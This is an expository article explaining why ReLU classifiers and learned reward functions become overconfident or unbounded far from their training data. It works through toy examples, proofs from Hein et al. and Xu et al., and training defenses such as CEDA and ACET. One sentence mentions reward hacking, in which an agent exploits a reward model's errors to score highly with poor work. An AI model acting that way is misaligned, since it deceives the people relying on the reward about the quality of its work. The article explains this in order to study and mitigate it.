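# High confidence far from training data in ReLU networks and learned reward functions

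## ReLU networks, learned rewards and what confidence means

A ReLU network is a neural network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Engineers use such networks to classify images, to predict quantities and, in reinforcement learning, to score an agent's behaviour in place of a human judge. They usually work well on inputs that resemble the training data. Far from that data, a classifier can assign a probability close to 1 to one of its classes, and a learned score can become very large, even though no data supports either output. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. As an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, the network's output eventually follows a straight line. If that line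 slopes upward, the output grows without limit.

### Units, layers and scores

A unit takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total z:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

So ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. A unit is active when its total is positive, and when the total is negative it outputs zero and contributes nothing to later layers.

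A layer is a group of units that all read the same inputs, each with its own weights. If a matrix W holds the weights and a vector b the biases, the layer turns an input vector g into ReLU(Wg + b), where ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. The last layer computes Wg + b without the ReLU, so the final output can be positive or negative and of any size. Hein and colleagues point out that the convolutional layers and skip connections of image networks are also linear maps, so the same description covers them.

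Training adjusts a network's weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. The loss is computed only from those examples, so training never directly checks the network's output on inputs unlike any of them.

A classifier has one output per class. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

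P(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Adding 100 to all three logits changes nothing, because the common factor cancels, so only the gaps between logits matter. The classifier's confidence is the highest of the probabilities, here 66.5%. With two classes the softmax reduces to the logistic function, or sigmoid, of the gap d between the two logits:

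sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1 whatever the logits are, so they always have the form of probabilities, but whether they match how often the classifier is right has to be measured. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 0.8 confidence are right. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. A five-layer network of 1990s design was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy. But calibration is an average over inputs of the same kind as the training data, and the paper's methods for improving it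 assume such inputs. A calibrated classifier can still output 99% for an input unlike anything in its training set.

### How an agent gets a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) so that it collects as much reward as possible. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks don't come with such a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where there is no obvious way to define success in terms of the robot's sensors.

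The alternative is to learn the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes fitting a reward function to feedback from the user, then training the agent to maximise that function. The agent therefore maximises a fitted function, including any errors in the fit.

The feedback can take forms such as demonstrations of the task or numerical scores. If it consists of scores or rewards measured by an instrument, fitting the network is ordinary regression. The network takes a situation x and outputs R(x), and training reduces the squared difference between R(x) and the measured value. R(x) is therefore in the same units as the measurements.

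People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their network converts a pair of rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B))

Here R(A) is the reward added up over clip A. The formula comes from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which each item has a hidden positive strength and A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula by writing each strength as exp(R) and dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)), which gives the logistic function of the gap R(A) − R(B). This is the two-class softmax again, with the rewards as logits. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference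 between two ratings estimating who will win.

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the choice the person made. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. They taught one agent to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

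Chatbots learn from human preferences in much the same way. The usual way to build a reward model is to replace the layer of a trained language model that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs one number (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). These reward models range from 350 million parameters to the size of a 70-billion-parameter language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that developers then freeze the reward model and train the chatbot to maximise its output, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Many language models use smooth relatives of ReLU, so exact results about ReLU networks don't automatically apply to them.

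A reward learned from comparisons has no meaningful absolute level. Adding 100 to R everywhere leaves every difference in reward unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the loss don't change either. This is why Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread before giving it to the agent. A reward fitted by regression does have a meaningful level, because the measurements fix it.

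### A reward for speed

A small invented example makes all this concrete. Suppose a designer wants a vehicle to move briskly, and every training example has a speed x between 0 and 10. The fitted reward is

R(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 6)

This is a complete ReLU network with one input, two units and one output. The unit ReLU(x) is active at every positive speed and adds 1 to the reward for each extra unit of speed. The unit ReLU(x − 6) outputs zero up to speed 6, and above that it takes back half a point for each extra unit. The reward climbs with slope 1 up to speed 6 and with slope 0.5 from there to 10, so faster is always better but the gains shrink near the top. At the upper end of the data:

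R(9) = 9 − 0.5·3 = 7.5

R(10) = 10 − 0.5·4 = 8

This function could have been learned from measured rewards, such as 7.5 at speed 9 and 8 at speed 10, or from people's choices of the better run in each pair. If it was learned from choices, only the difference between the two rewards matters. The predicted preference for speed 10 over speed 9 is sigmoid(8 − 7.5) = sigmoid(0.5), or about 62%, so if the model fits, people will choose speed 10 in roughly 62 of every 100 such comparisons. At lower speeds, where the slope is steeper, the predicted preference for speed 6 over speed 5 is sigmoid(1), or about 73%.

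An agent that maximises R gains from speeding up at every point in this range, and nothing in the formula shows that the evidence stops at 10.

### Three outputs that people call confident

The word "confident" gets attached to all the outputs described so far, and they mean different things.

A class probability estimates how likely a label from a fixed list is to be correct. We can check these estimates by counting how often the labels are correct, at least on inputs like the training data. But the probabilities sum to 1 over the list even when the correct answer isn't on it. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits will divide 100% among the ten digits when given a photograph of a shoe.

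A preference probability only compares two options. The 62% above is how often a judge would pick speed 10 over speed 9, and it would be the same if both speeds were terrible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted preference therefore can't exceed 0.9 + 0.05, or 95%. This cap doesn't limit the reward, since the gap between R(A) and R(B) can keep growing while the probability stays just under 95%.

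A bare reward such as R(10) = 8 has no margin of error and isn't a probability. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes conventional reward models as deterministic functions that output a single number, and connects this with reward hacking, where an agent exploits the reward model's errors to score highly with poor work. When people call a reward model confident about some output, they often just mean that the number is high. A high number rates the output as good but doesn't show how much evidence supports the rating. The agent receives the same 8 whether ten thousand comparisons support it or none. Passing two rewards through the sigmoid doesn't add this information, because the resulting probability depends only on those two numbers.

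The model needs another output to express uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the common design, in which the model outputs a reward R and an uncertainty u. These give an upper bound, R + k·u, and a lower bound, R − k·u, where k is a positive number chosen by the designer. A cautious agent maximises the lower bound. If u were 0.5 at speed 10 and k were 2, the agent would receive 7 instead of 8. This protects against errors in R only if u is large where R is unreliable.

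### Uncertainty from missing data

A preference of 62% expresses uncertainty in one sense. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, as with a coin flip, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In their example, a person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about the result of a coin flip, but a dictionary settles the question. In another example, which they borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from very little data.

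The 62% resembles the forecaster's 50%. Judges may really split that way between speeds 10 and 9, in which case more comparisons would only make the estimate more precise. But the same 62% could be computed for two speeds that no judge ever saw, and a reader couldn't distinguish the two cases from the number alone.

Epistemic uncertainty ought to be higher where there is no data, for a reason that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts in terms of a list of plausible models. Each observation strikes off the models that disagree with it, and in a region without observations the list stays long. The speed example shows this exactly. Add a third unit to the network:

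R_c(x) = R(x) − c·ReLU(x − 10)

For every speed from 0 to 10 the new unit outputs zero, so the function fits the training data equally well whatever the value of c. Past 10, the reward keeps rising for some values of c and turns downward for others, as it should if high speeds are dangerous. If c could be anything from −1 to 1, the highest and lowest candidate rewards differ by twice the distance past 10. A good measure of uncertainty would be small at speed 9, where all the candidates agree, and would grow as speed rises past 10. How fast it should grow depends on which values of c one considers plausible, and the training data has no bearing on that.

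*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that shrinks with more data, is too loose. In its construction, every training example comes from one location, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit determines the label at a second location. Any number of examples from the first location leaves the hidden bit completely unknown, but a single example from the second reveals it. Similarly, a million more comparisons at speeds between 0 and 10 would give us no information about c, but one exact measurement at a speed above 10 would determine it. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore be defined as uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and shrinks with data from the relevant region.

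"Far from the data" needs a similar qualification. When the input is a single speed, the distance is obvious. For images, we can measure distance between the raw pixels or between the features a network computes from them, and two images may be far apart by one measure and close by the other.

Hein and colleagues treat low confidence on inputs far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. On such inputs, a self-driving car should turn to other sensors and a diagnostic system should call in a doctor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian objection that if a system has to decide now, it may not matter whether its uncertainty comes from randomness or from ignorance, and one probability is enough. They reply that a system can often refuse, wait, or collect more information first. An agent that maximises a learned reward for speed usually has an option of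 this kind, because it can stay at a speed that people have judged.

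## Why predictions become straight lines outside the data

In the vehicle example, the reward is R(x) = 0.5x + 3 at every speed above 6. Both units are active there, and the network has no third unit to bend the line again, so the same formula applies at speed 10, where the data ends, and at speed 1,000. A larger network has more bends, but only finitely many, so its output is also a straight line past the last one.

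### One formula for each region

Once we know which units of a network are active, only multiplications and additions remain, and we can collect them into a single formula. Take a network with two inputs, two units in its first layer and one in its second:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h3 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2 + 1)

f = 2·h3

For the input (4, 2) the three totals are 4, 2 and 1. All of them are positive, so we can drop the ReLUs and substitute:

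f = 2·((x1 + x2 − 2) − 2·(x1 − x2) + 1) = −2·x1 + 6·x2 − 2

This formula gives 2 at (4, 2), as the original definition does, and it is correct at every other input that activates the same three units. With x as the pair (x1, x2), the formula is f(x) = Vx + a, where V = (−2, 6) and a = −2. Closer to the origin, at (0.2, 0.1), the total of h1 is negative and the other two are positive. Substituting again with h1 = 0 gives f(x) = −4·x1 + 4·x2 + 2, so both V and a change.

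Hein and colleagues write out this substitution for any number of layers. They replace each ReLU layer with a matrix Σ that has a 1 on its diagonal for every active unit and zeros everywhere else. With weights W1, W2, W3 and biases b1, b2, b3, a network with two hidden layers becomes

V = W3 Σ2 W2 Σ1 W1

a = b3 + W3 Σ2 b2 + W3 Σ2 W2 Σ1 b1

Σ1 and Σ2 depend on the input only through which units are active, so V and a stay constant as long as the same units are active. The algebra also covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number α instead of setting them to zero. The diagonal entries for inactive units are then α.

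A linear region is a set of inputs with the same active units. In the example, the region around (4, 2) consists of the inputs that satisfy

x1 + x2 > 2, x1 > x2 and −x1 + 3·x2 > 1

Each condition selects one side of a straight line in the plane. This holds even for the last one, which describes a unit in the second layer, because the total of h3 is a linear formula in x1 and x2 as long as h1 and h2 are both active. The same reasoning works layer by layer in a network of any depth, so every region is an overlap of half-spaces. Every region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. The number of regions is finite because N units have at most 2^N combinations of active and inactive. In the example, three units have eight possible combinations, and six occur.

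### Why every ray ends in one region

A ray from the origin is the set of inputs tv, where v is a fixed direction and t runs from 0 upwards. In the example, the direction (2, 1) gives the inputs (2t, t), and the ray crosses four regions:

| t | Active units | Formula in the region | Output along the ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | h2, h3 | −4·x1 + 4·x2 + 2 | 2 − 4t |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | h2 | 0 | 0 |
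| 2/3 to 1 | h1, h2 | 0 | 0 |
| above 1 | h1, h2, h3 | −2·x1 + 6·x2 − 2 | 2t − 2 |

After t = 1 the ray never leaves the fourth region, and the output climbs by 2 for every unit of t.

Hein and colleagues prove that this happens on every ray in every ReLU network, using only the two facts about regions from above. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. There are finitely many regions, so they divide the ray into finitely many stretches. Because the ray is infinitely long, one of these stretches must be too, and it must be the last because nothing can come after it.

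On that last stretch the output is

f(tv) = t·(Vv) + a

which is a straight line in t with slope Vv. The slope depends on the direction. The ray in direction (3, 2) ends in the same region as the ray in the table, but there the output climbs by 6 per unit of t. In direction (1, 0) the ray ends in a region where h3 is inactive, and the output stays at zero. Only regions that extend to infinity, the outer regions, can contain the end of a ray. The origin plays no special part in the proof, so we can also start from a training example and move away from it in any direction. In a classifier each logit follows its own line, and the gaps between those lines drive the class probabilities towards certainty.

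The lemma puts no limit on how far out the last bend can be. Adding the unit ReLU(x − 1,000,000) to the speed reward creates a bend at a speed of one million, and the lemma still holds. The lemma also doesn't determine the slope of the final line, which can be flat. For any finite set of data points with a single input, Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, construct a ReLU network that passes exactly through every point, runs straight between neighbouring points and stays constant beyond the two outermost ones. Likewise, if c = 0.5 in the speed reward, the extra term −c·ReLU(x − 10) cancels the remaining slope, and the reward stays at 8 for all speeds above 10. The line a network follows depends on training.

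### How soon the line becomes straight

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a sharper result about trained networks. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer (two-layer networks, counting the output layer) trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The theorem also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime.

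A gradient step that corrects the output at one training input also shifts the output at other inputs, because all inputs share the same weights. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly a correction at x′ moves the output at x. To compute it, one takes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at each of the two inputs and forms their inner product. In an ordinary network K changes as the weights change. If the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimally small steps, K stays constant throughout training. The trained network is then a weighted sum of similarities to the n training inputs:

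f(x) = c_1·K(x, x_1) + … + c_n·K(x, x_n)

The coefficients c_1 to c_n take the values that make f match every training label.

Xu and colleagues use an equivalent description in which the network has infinitely many fixed features, and training finds the smallest weights on those features that fit all the data. Each feature comes from a random direction w. It is active when the inner product w·x is positive and zero when w·x is negative, much like a ReLU unit whose incoming weights never change.

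The theorem compares the output at a distant point tv with the output a further step h along the same ray. As t grows, the slope between them,

(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h

approaches a fixed number β_v, which depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the slope within ε of β_v, a distance of the order of 1/ε is enough. In other words, the slope converges at rate O(1/t), so the bound on the remaining error is a tenth as large at ten times the distance.

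To account for the bias, Xu and colleagues append a constant 1 to every input, so the point at distance t along direction v becomes (tv, 1). As t grows, this vector turns towards (v, 0), and the angle between them is arctan(1/t). Only features whose switching boundary lies inside that angle can still turn on or off farther out. Since the directions w are random with no preferred orientation, the share of such features is the angle divided by 180 degrees, which is about 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100.

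A feature also has a bigger effect on the output the farther out it switches, so the proof has to show that switches become rare fast enough to make up for this. Between t and t + h, the share of features that switch is of order h/(t(t + h)). Multiplying by t, to account for how the features grow, and dividing by h to get a slope gives 1/(t + h), which still goes to zero as t grows.

The ray lemma doesn't imply any of this. It relies on the number of regions being finite, which no longer holds for an infinitely wide network because it has infinitely many units. The theorem also doesn't directly cover real networks, which have finite width and often more than two layers.

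Xu and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks too. They trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer on simple non-linear functions of one, two or eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they drew 5,000 random directions. In each direction they recorded the network's output at regular steps, starting at the edge of the training data and continuing for ten times the data's range, and fitted a straight line to those outputs. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for, which is 1 when the outputs lie exactly on the line.

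In the paper's main text, R² is given as always greater than 0.99, but in its appendix, as greater than 0.99 for more than 96% of the results. The appendix figure is probably safer to quote. An R² of 0.99 is also a little less impressive than it sounds, since the parabola x² would score about 0.955 over a stretch of that length. Still, nearly all the networks' outputs scored above 0.99, so they were much straighter than the parabola.

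The networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, which is consistent with straight-line predictions. A quadratic keeps getting steeper, a cosine keeps turning back, and a square root keeps flattening out, so no straight line matches any of them for long. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues work through the quadratic case in *Exactness at Inference* (2026). A ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at x = 3 and continues roughly as 6x − 9. This line gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900.

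Xu and colleagues also found that, with suitable training settings, the networks could extrapolate a non-linear function, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. This function bends where an input crosses zero but is straight along every ray from the origin. The results varied more with the training settings than they did for linear functions.

### When the straight line is correct

If the true function is linear, a straight continuation can be exactly right. Xu and colleagues prove, again for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, that if the training data covers all directions, the network converges to the true function as the number of examples grows, even arbitrarily far from the data. Covering all directions means that the set the training inputs come from contains a connected piece that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does.

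With d inputs, 2d training examples are enough if they are d mutually perpendicular points and their opposites. Xu and colleagues checked this by computing the infinitely wide network directly on 100 random training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero to within the computer's precision.

A one-input example shows why every direction matters. Suppose the true function is g(x) = 2x, every training input is positive, and the network has no bias. Each feature is then active only for inputs with the same sign as its w. The data determines the combined effect of the features with positive w. The features with negative w are zero on every training example, so they can't improve the fit, and the smallest-weight solution gives them zero weight. The trained network therefore outputs 2x for every positive input and 0 for every negative one, including −3, where the correct output is −6.

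A linear regression wouldn't make this mistake, because it has one slope for the whole line, so data on one side also determines the slope on the other. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side, so it is more flexible but needs more data to fit correctly. With more input variables, the same problem appears whenever the data doesn't cover some directions.

Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear functions with inputs within ±5 or ±10 and tested them on inputs up to ±50. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when it held one input at a constant 0.1 or kept some inputs always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why spurious correlations hurt extrapolation. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, some combinations of features are missing from training, and the network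 may extrapolate incorrectly to them.

Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers the absolute value |x| and extrapolates it with essentially no error, because the data contains the function's only bend and some of the straight line on each side of it. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, but a network trained on three of the teeth won't produce the other forty-seven. The speed reward has the same problem if high speeds become dangerous somewhere above 10.

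Designers can sometimes make a problem linear by changing the inputs. Xu and colleagues tried this with a network that predicts the next velocity of each of several bodies moving under gravity. When the inputs were masses, positions and velocities, the true function was non-linear, and the network predicted poorly for masses and distances outside the training range. When they added an input that already contained the other body's mass and the inverse-square dependence on distance, the network had only linear functions to learn, and it extrapolated better. This works only if someone already knows the law well enough to build it into the inputs.

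### Other activation functions

Networks with smooth activation functions have no linear regions, so the ray lemma doesn't apply to them. Their behaviour far from the data depends on what the activation function does for large inputs.

Xu and colleagues tested tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1), cosine, and the square function as alternatives to ReLU. Networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the function they were learning. Tanh networks could extend a sum of tanh functions but not the other targets, and only when the training data covered a wide enough range. The training inputs in this test ran from −100 to 100. Tanh is nearly flat beyond ±3, so the training data already included the flat parts that the network had to continue.

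Two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not. The extra layers square already squared values, producing polynomials of much higher degree that can grow far faster than a quadratic outside the training data. Cosine networks were hard to train with many input variables, so Xu and colleagues only tried them with one or two.

Sigmoid units level off at both ends, like tanh. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network with 64 units on x² between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, its output settled at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training target was higher than 9. Because the output is bounded, its error still grows as x² grows.

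Transformers, the networks behind most language models, often use GELU, which multiplies a unit's total input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The result is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. A single GELU unit therefore rises on one side and flattens on the other, but this doesn't guarantee that a network of them will flatten on either side.

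The network usually rises on both. A unit with a positive input weight rises to the right, and a unit with a negative input weight rises to the left. Adding one of each gives

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·erf(x/√2)

where erf, the error function, approaches 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. The sum is about 0.68 at x = 1 and 2.99 at x = 3, and farther out it is practically equal to |x|. The same thing happens with ReLU, since a ReLU unit is also flat on one side and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is exactly |x|.

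Rocha and colleagues measured this in a trained GELU network with 64 hidden units, again fitted to x² between −3 and 3. Of the units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Far from the data, the output had a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so it rose in both directions. The output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, but the true value at both points is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks, so it would have looked like the best of the three in a test just outside the data.

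They repeated the experiment with widths from 4 to 128 units and three random starts. Of the 15 networks, 14 had units of both signs and rose on both sides. In the other network, every input weight ended up positive, and the output on the left settled at a constant. That network also fitted the data worse than the others of its width. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about unbounded growth to regression networks without normalization. This excludes standard transformers, whose layer normalization rescales the activations for each input.

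## Why a classifier's confidence approaches certainty

Suppose a classifier sorts fruit into apples and melons using only the weight w in kilograms. Its training data ends at 1 kg, and its logits are

melon: 4w − 1

apple: 1 − w

The melon score minus the apple score is 5w − 2, where w is the weight in kilograms. At 0.2 kg this gap is −1, and the classifier gives apple a probability of 73%. At 1 kg the gap is 3, and melon has a probability of 95.3%. Both scores remain linear above 1 kg, so every extra kilogram adds 5 to the gap. The gap reaches 6.9 at 1.78 kg, where the probability of melon is 99.9% because exp(−6.9) is about 1/1,000. A 30 kg suitcase has a gap of 148, so the classifier labels the suitcase a melon with a probability within 10^−64 of 1.

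Hein and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the confidence of a ReLU classifier with any number of inputs and classes approaches certainty as the input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

### The theorem and its proof

On each linear region, the classifier's logits are Vx + a, where V has one row of slopes per class. By the theorem, if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class whose probability tends to 1 as we multiply x by larger and larger factors.

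The ray lemma supplies the first step. Beyond some distance, all the points tx lie in one outer region. The logit of class k there is

s_k·t + a_k

where the slope s_k is the inner product of x with row k of V. Now let k be the class with the largest slope, and divide the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of its logit:

P(class k) = 1 / (1 + sum over all other classes j of exp(−(s_k − s_j)·t + a_j − a_k))

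If s_k is strictly larger than every other slope, each exponential shrinks towards zero as t grows, and the probability tends to 1. The constants a_j and a_k only affect how soon this happens.

The largest slope also has to be unique. Classes j and k have equal slopes when x is perpendicular to the difference between their rows. Because the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this form a flat surface through the origin, which is a line if x has two components and a plane if it has three. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so there are finitely many such surfaces. Together they have zero volume, which is why the theorem holds for "almost every" input.

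With more classes, reaching the same confidence takes a slightly larger gap between the largest logit and the others. If the other logits are all equal, 99.9% confidence takes a gap of 9.1 with nine of them and 11.5 with 99. Because the gap grows without limit, it eventually exceeds both values. The proof also works for networks with average or max pooling, since these layers are piecewise linear too.

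A predicted preference is a two-class softmax, so it follows the same pattern. In the speed example, the gap between the rewards for speed x and speed 10 is 0.5x − 5 for any x above 6. The gap reaches 6.9 at a speed of about 24, where the model predicts with 99.9% probability that a judge would prefer speed 24 to speed 10, although no judge has seen a speed above 10.

### Identical slopes and tied directions

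Hein and colleagues call their condition very weak and find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate it unless its output is constant. If one region did have identical rows, the theorem would fail only for inputs that end up in that region. The researchers don't prove that trained networks meet the condition or measure how often networks do.

In a small network, confidence can easily fail to approach certainty. Suppose the three-unit network from the ray table, whose last hidden layer is the single unit h3, has two logits, 2·h3 and 1 − h3. In the direction (2, 1), h3 grows as t − 1, so the gap between the logits is 3t − 4 and the confidence reaches 99.9% at about t = 3.6. In the direction (1, 0), h3 is inactive, so the logits stay at 0 and 1 and the confidence stays at 73% however far out we go. In about two-thirds of all directions, h3 eventually stops changing and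 the confidence settles at either 73% or 88%.

Image classifiers usually have hundreds of units in the last hidden layer. The difference between two rows of V is a weighted sum of those units' slopes, so the rows are identical only if every unit is flat or the weighted slopes cancel exactly. Identical rows seem very unlikely with 500 units, though they are common with one.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. If two losing classes have identical rows, the winner's probability still tends to 1. If the two leading classes have identical rows, the probabilities of all the other classes tend to zero, and the leading two split the total according to their constants. If the constants differ by 1, the split is 73% to 27%.

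The exceptions to "almost every direction" run along the classifier's decision boundaries, where the two largest logits are equal. Suppose one outer region contains all points with two positive coordinates, the rows of V are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the constants are zero. The gap between the logits is then x1 − x2. In the direction (1, 1) the gap is always zero, so the confidence is 50% at any distance. A confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of about 6.9. The gap reaches that size at t = 6.9 in the direction (2, 1), but only at about t = 690 in the direction (1, 0.99). So there is no single distance beyond which the classifier is confident in every direction.

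Still, uncertain inputs become rare far from the origin. Inputs with a confidence below 99.9% form a strip around the boundary with a constant width of about 9.8. The strip covers about 6% of the directions in this region at a distance of 100 from the origin, and about 0.6% at a distance of 1,000.

### Images have a limited range

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every image lies inside a box, and the network's last bend along a ray may lie outside it. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, so they measured how much of the problem remains in that case.

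They trained one network on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100. They trained all the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that on its own reduces overconfidence.

They first tested the theorem directly by multiplying images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor needed was 1.5 for MNIST, 28.1 for SVHN, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. So the effect doesn't require extremely large distances, but most of the scaled inputs are no longer valid images because some pixels exceed the maximum value of 1.

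Clipping the scaled pixels to the range from 0 to 1 makes the images valid again. At a scaling factor of 8.1, it also turns about 88% of the pixels in a uniform noise image completely white. The networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the clipped images for MNIST and on at least 99.8% for the other three datasets. High confidence therefore also occurs within the valid pixel range, at least for this unusual kind of image.

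They also tested noise images without scaling them up. Half were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. They blurred all of them and then stretched the contrast back to the full range. The average confidence was 46.3% for the MNIST network, 72.0% for SVHN, 82.5% for CIFAR-10 and 61.4% for CIFAR-100. Ideally, a classifier would give every class equal probability on noise, which is 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100. The measured averages are much higher than that but well short of certainty.

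The networks did much worse on adversarial noise, which is made by starting from a noise image and searching for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that make the network as confident as possible. Each search took 200 small steps in the direction that raises the confidence. Afterward, the average confidence was 100% on all four datasets, though the images still looked like noise.

### Temperature scaling and rejection thresholds

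The usual fix for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 10, the fruit classifier's gap at 1 kg falls from 3 to 0.3, and its confidence falls from 95.3% to 57%. The suitcase's gap falls from 148 to 14.8, which still gives a confidence of 99.99996%. Lowering that to 60% would take a T of about 365, which would also lower the confidence for a 1 kg melon to 50.2%. Dividing by T makes the gap grow more slowly with weight, but it still grows without limit, so the probability still tends to 1.

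With a rejection threshold, the classifier rejects inputs on which its confidence is too low. At a threshold of 90%, the fruit classifier rejects a 0.6 kg melon, on which its confidence is 73%, but accepts the suitcase.

The image experiments show the same failure. Hein and colleagues report how much noise each network accepts when its confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of real test images. The MNIST network rejects practically all the ordinary noise, so a threshold can work well on some unfamiliar inputs. But the SVHN network accepts 32.5% of it, the CIFAR-10 network 81.8% and the CIFAR-100 network 92.8%. All four accept 100% of the adversarial noise.

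Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that only uses the classifier's outputs can identify these inputs. I would weaken this a little.

A rule that rejected every input with a gap larger than any in the training data would catch the suitcase. It would miss inputs that are far from the data in a direction where the gap grows slowly, because their gaps can still be within the training range.

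### Training on noise

If the outputs can't be repaired afterwards, training can try to make the network cautious in the first place. Hein and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of every training batch with noise images and adds a term to the loss:

loss = average cross-entropy on the training images + average over the noise images of log(highest class probability)

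The second term is lowest when all K classes get a probability of 1/K, so training pushes the network towards uniform predictions on noise.

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) uses the same loss but replaces each noise image with the nearby image that gets the highest confidence. It looks for that image in every training step with a 40-step search that changes the pixels by up to 0.3.

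On ordinary noise both methods worked perfectly, with an average confidence of 10% on the ten-class datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100. The results of Hein and colleagues on adversarial noise, with a longer search than in training, separate the two:

| Dataset | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 100% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
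| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

Except on MNIST, CEDA lowered the networks' confidence on the noise images themselves but not on nearby images. ACET lowered it on both, with little effect on accuracy. Test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST.

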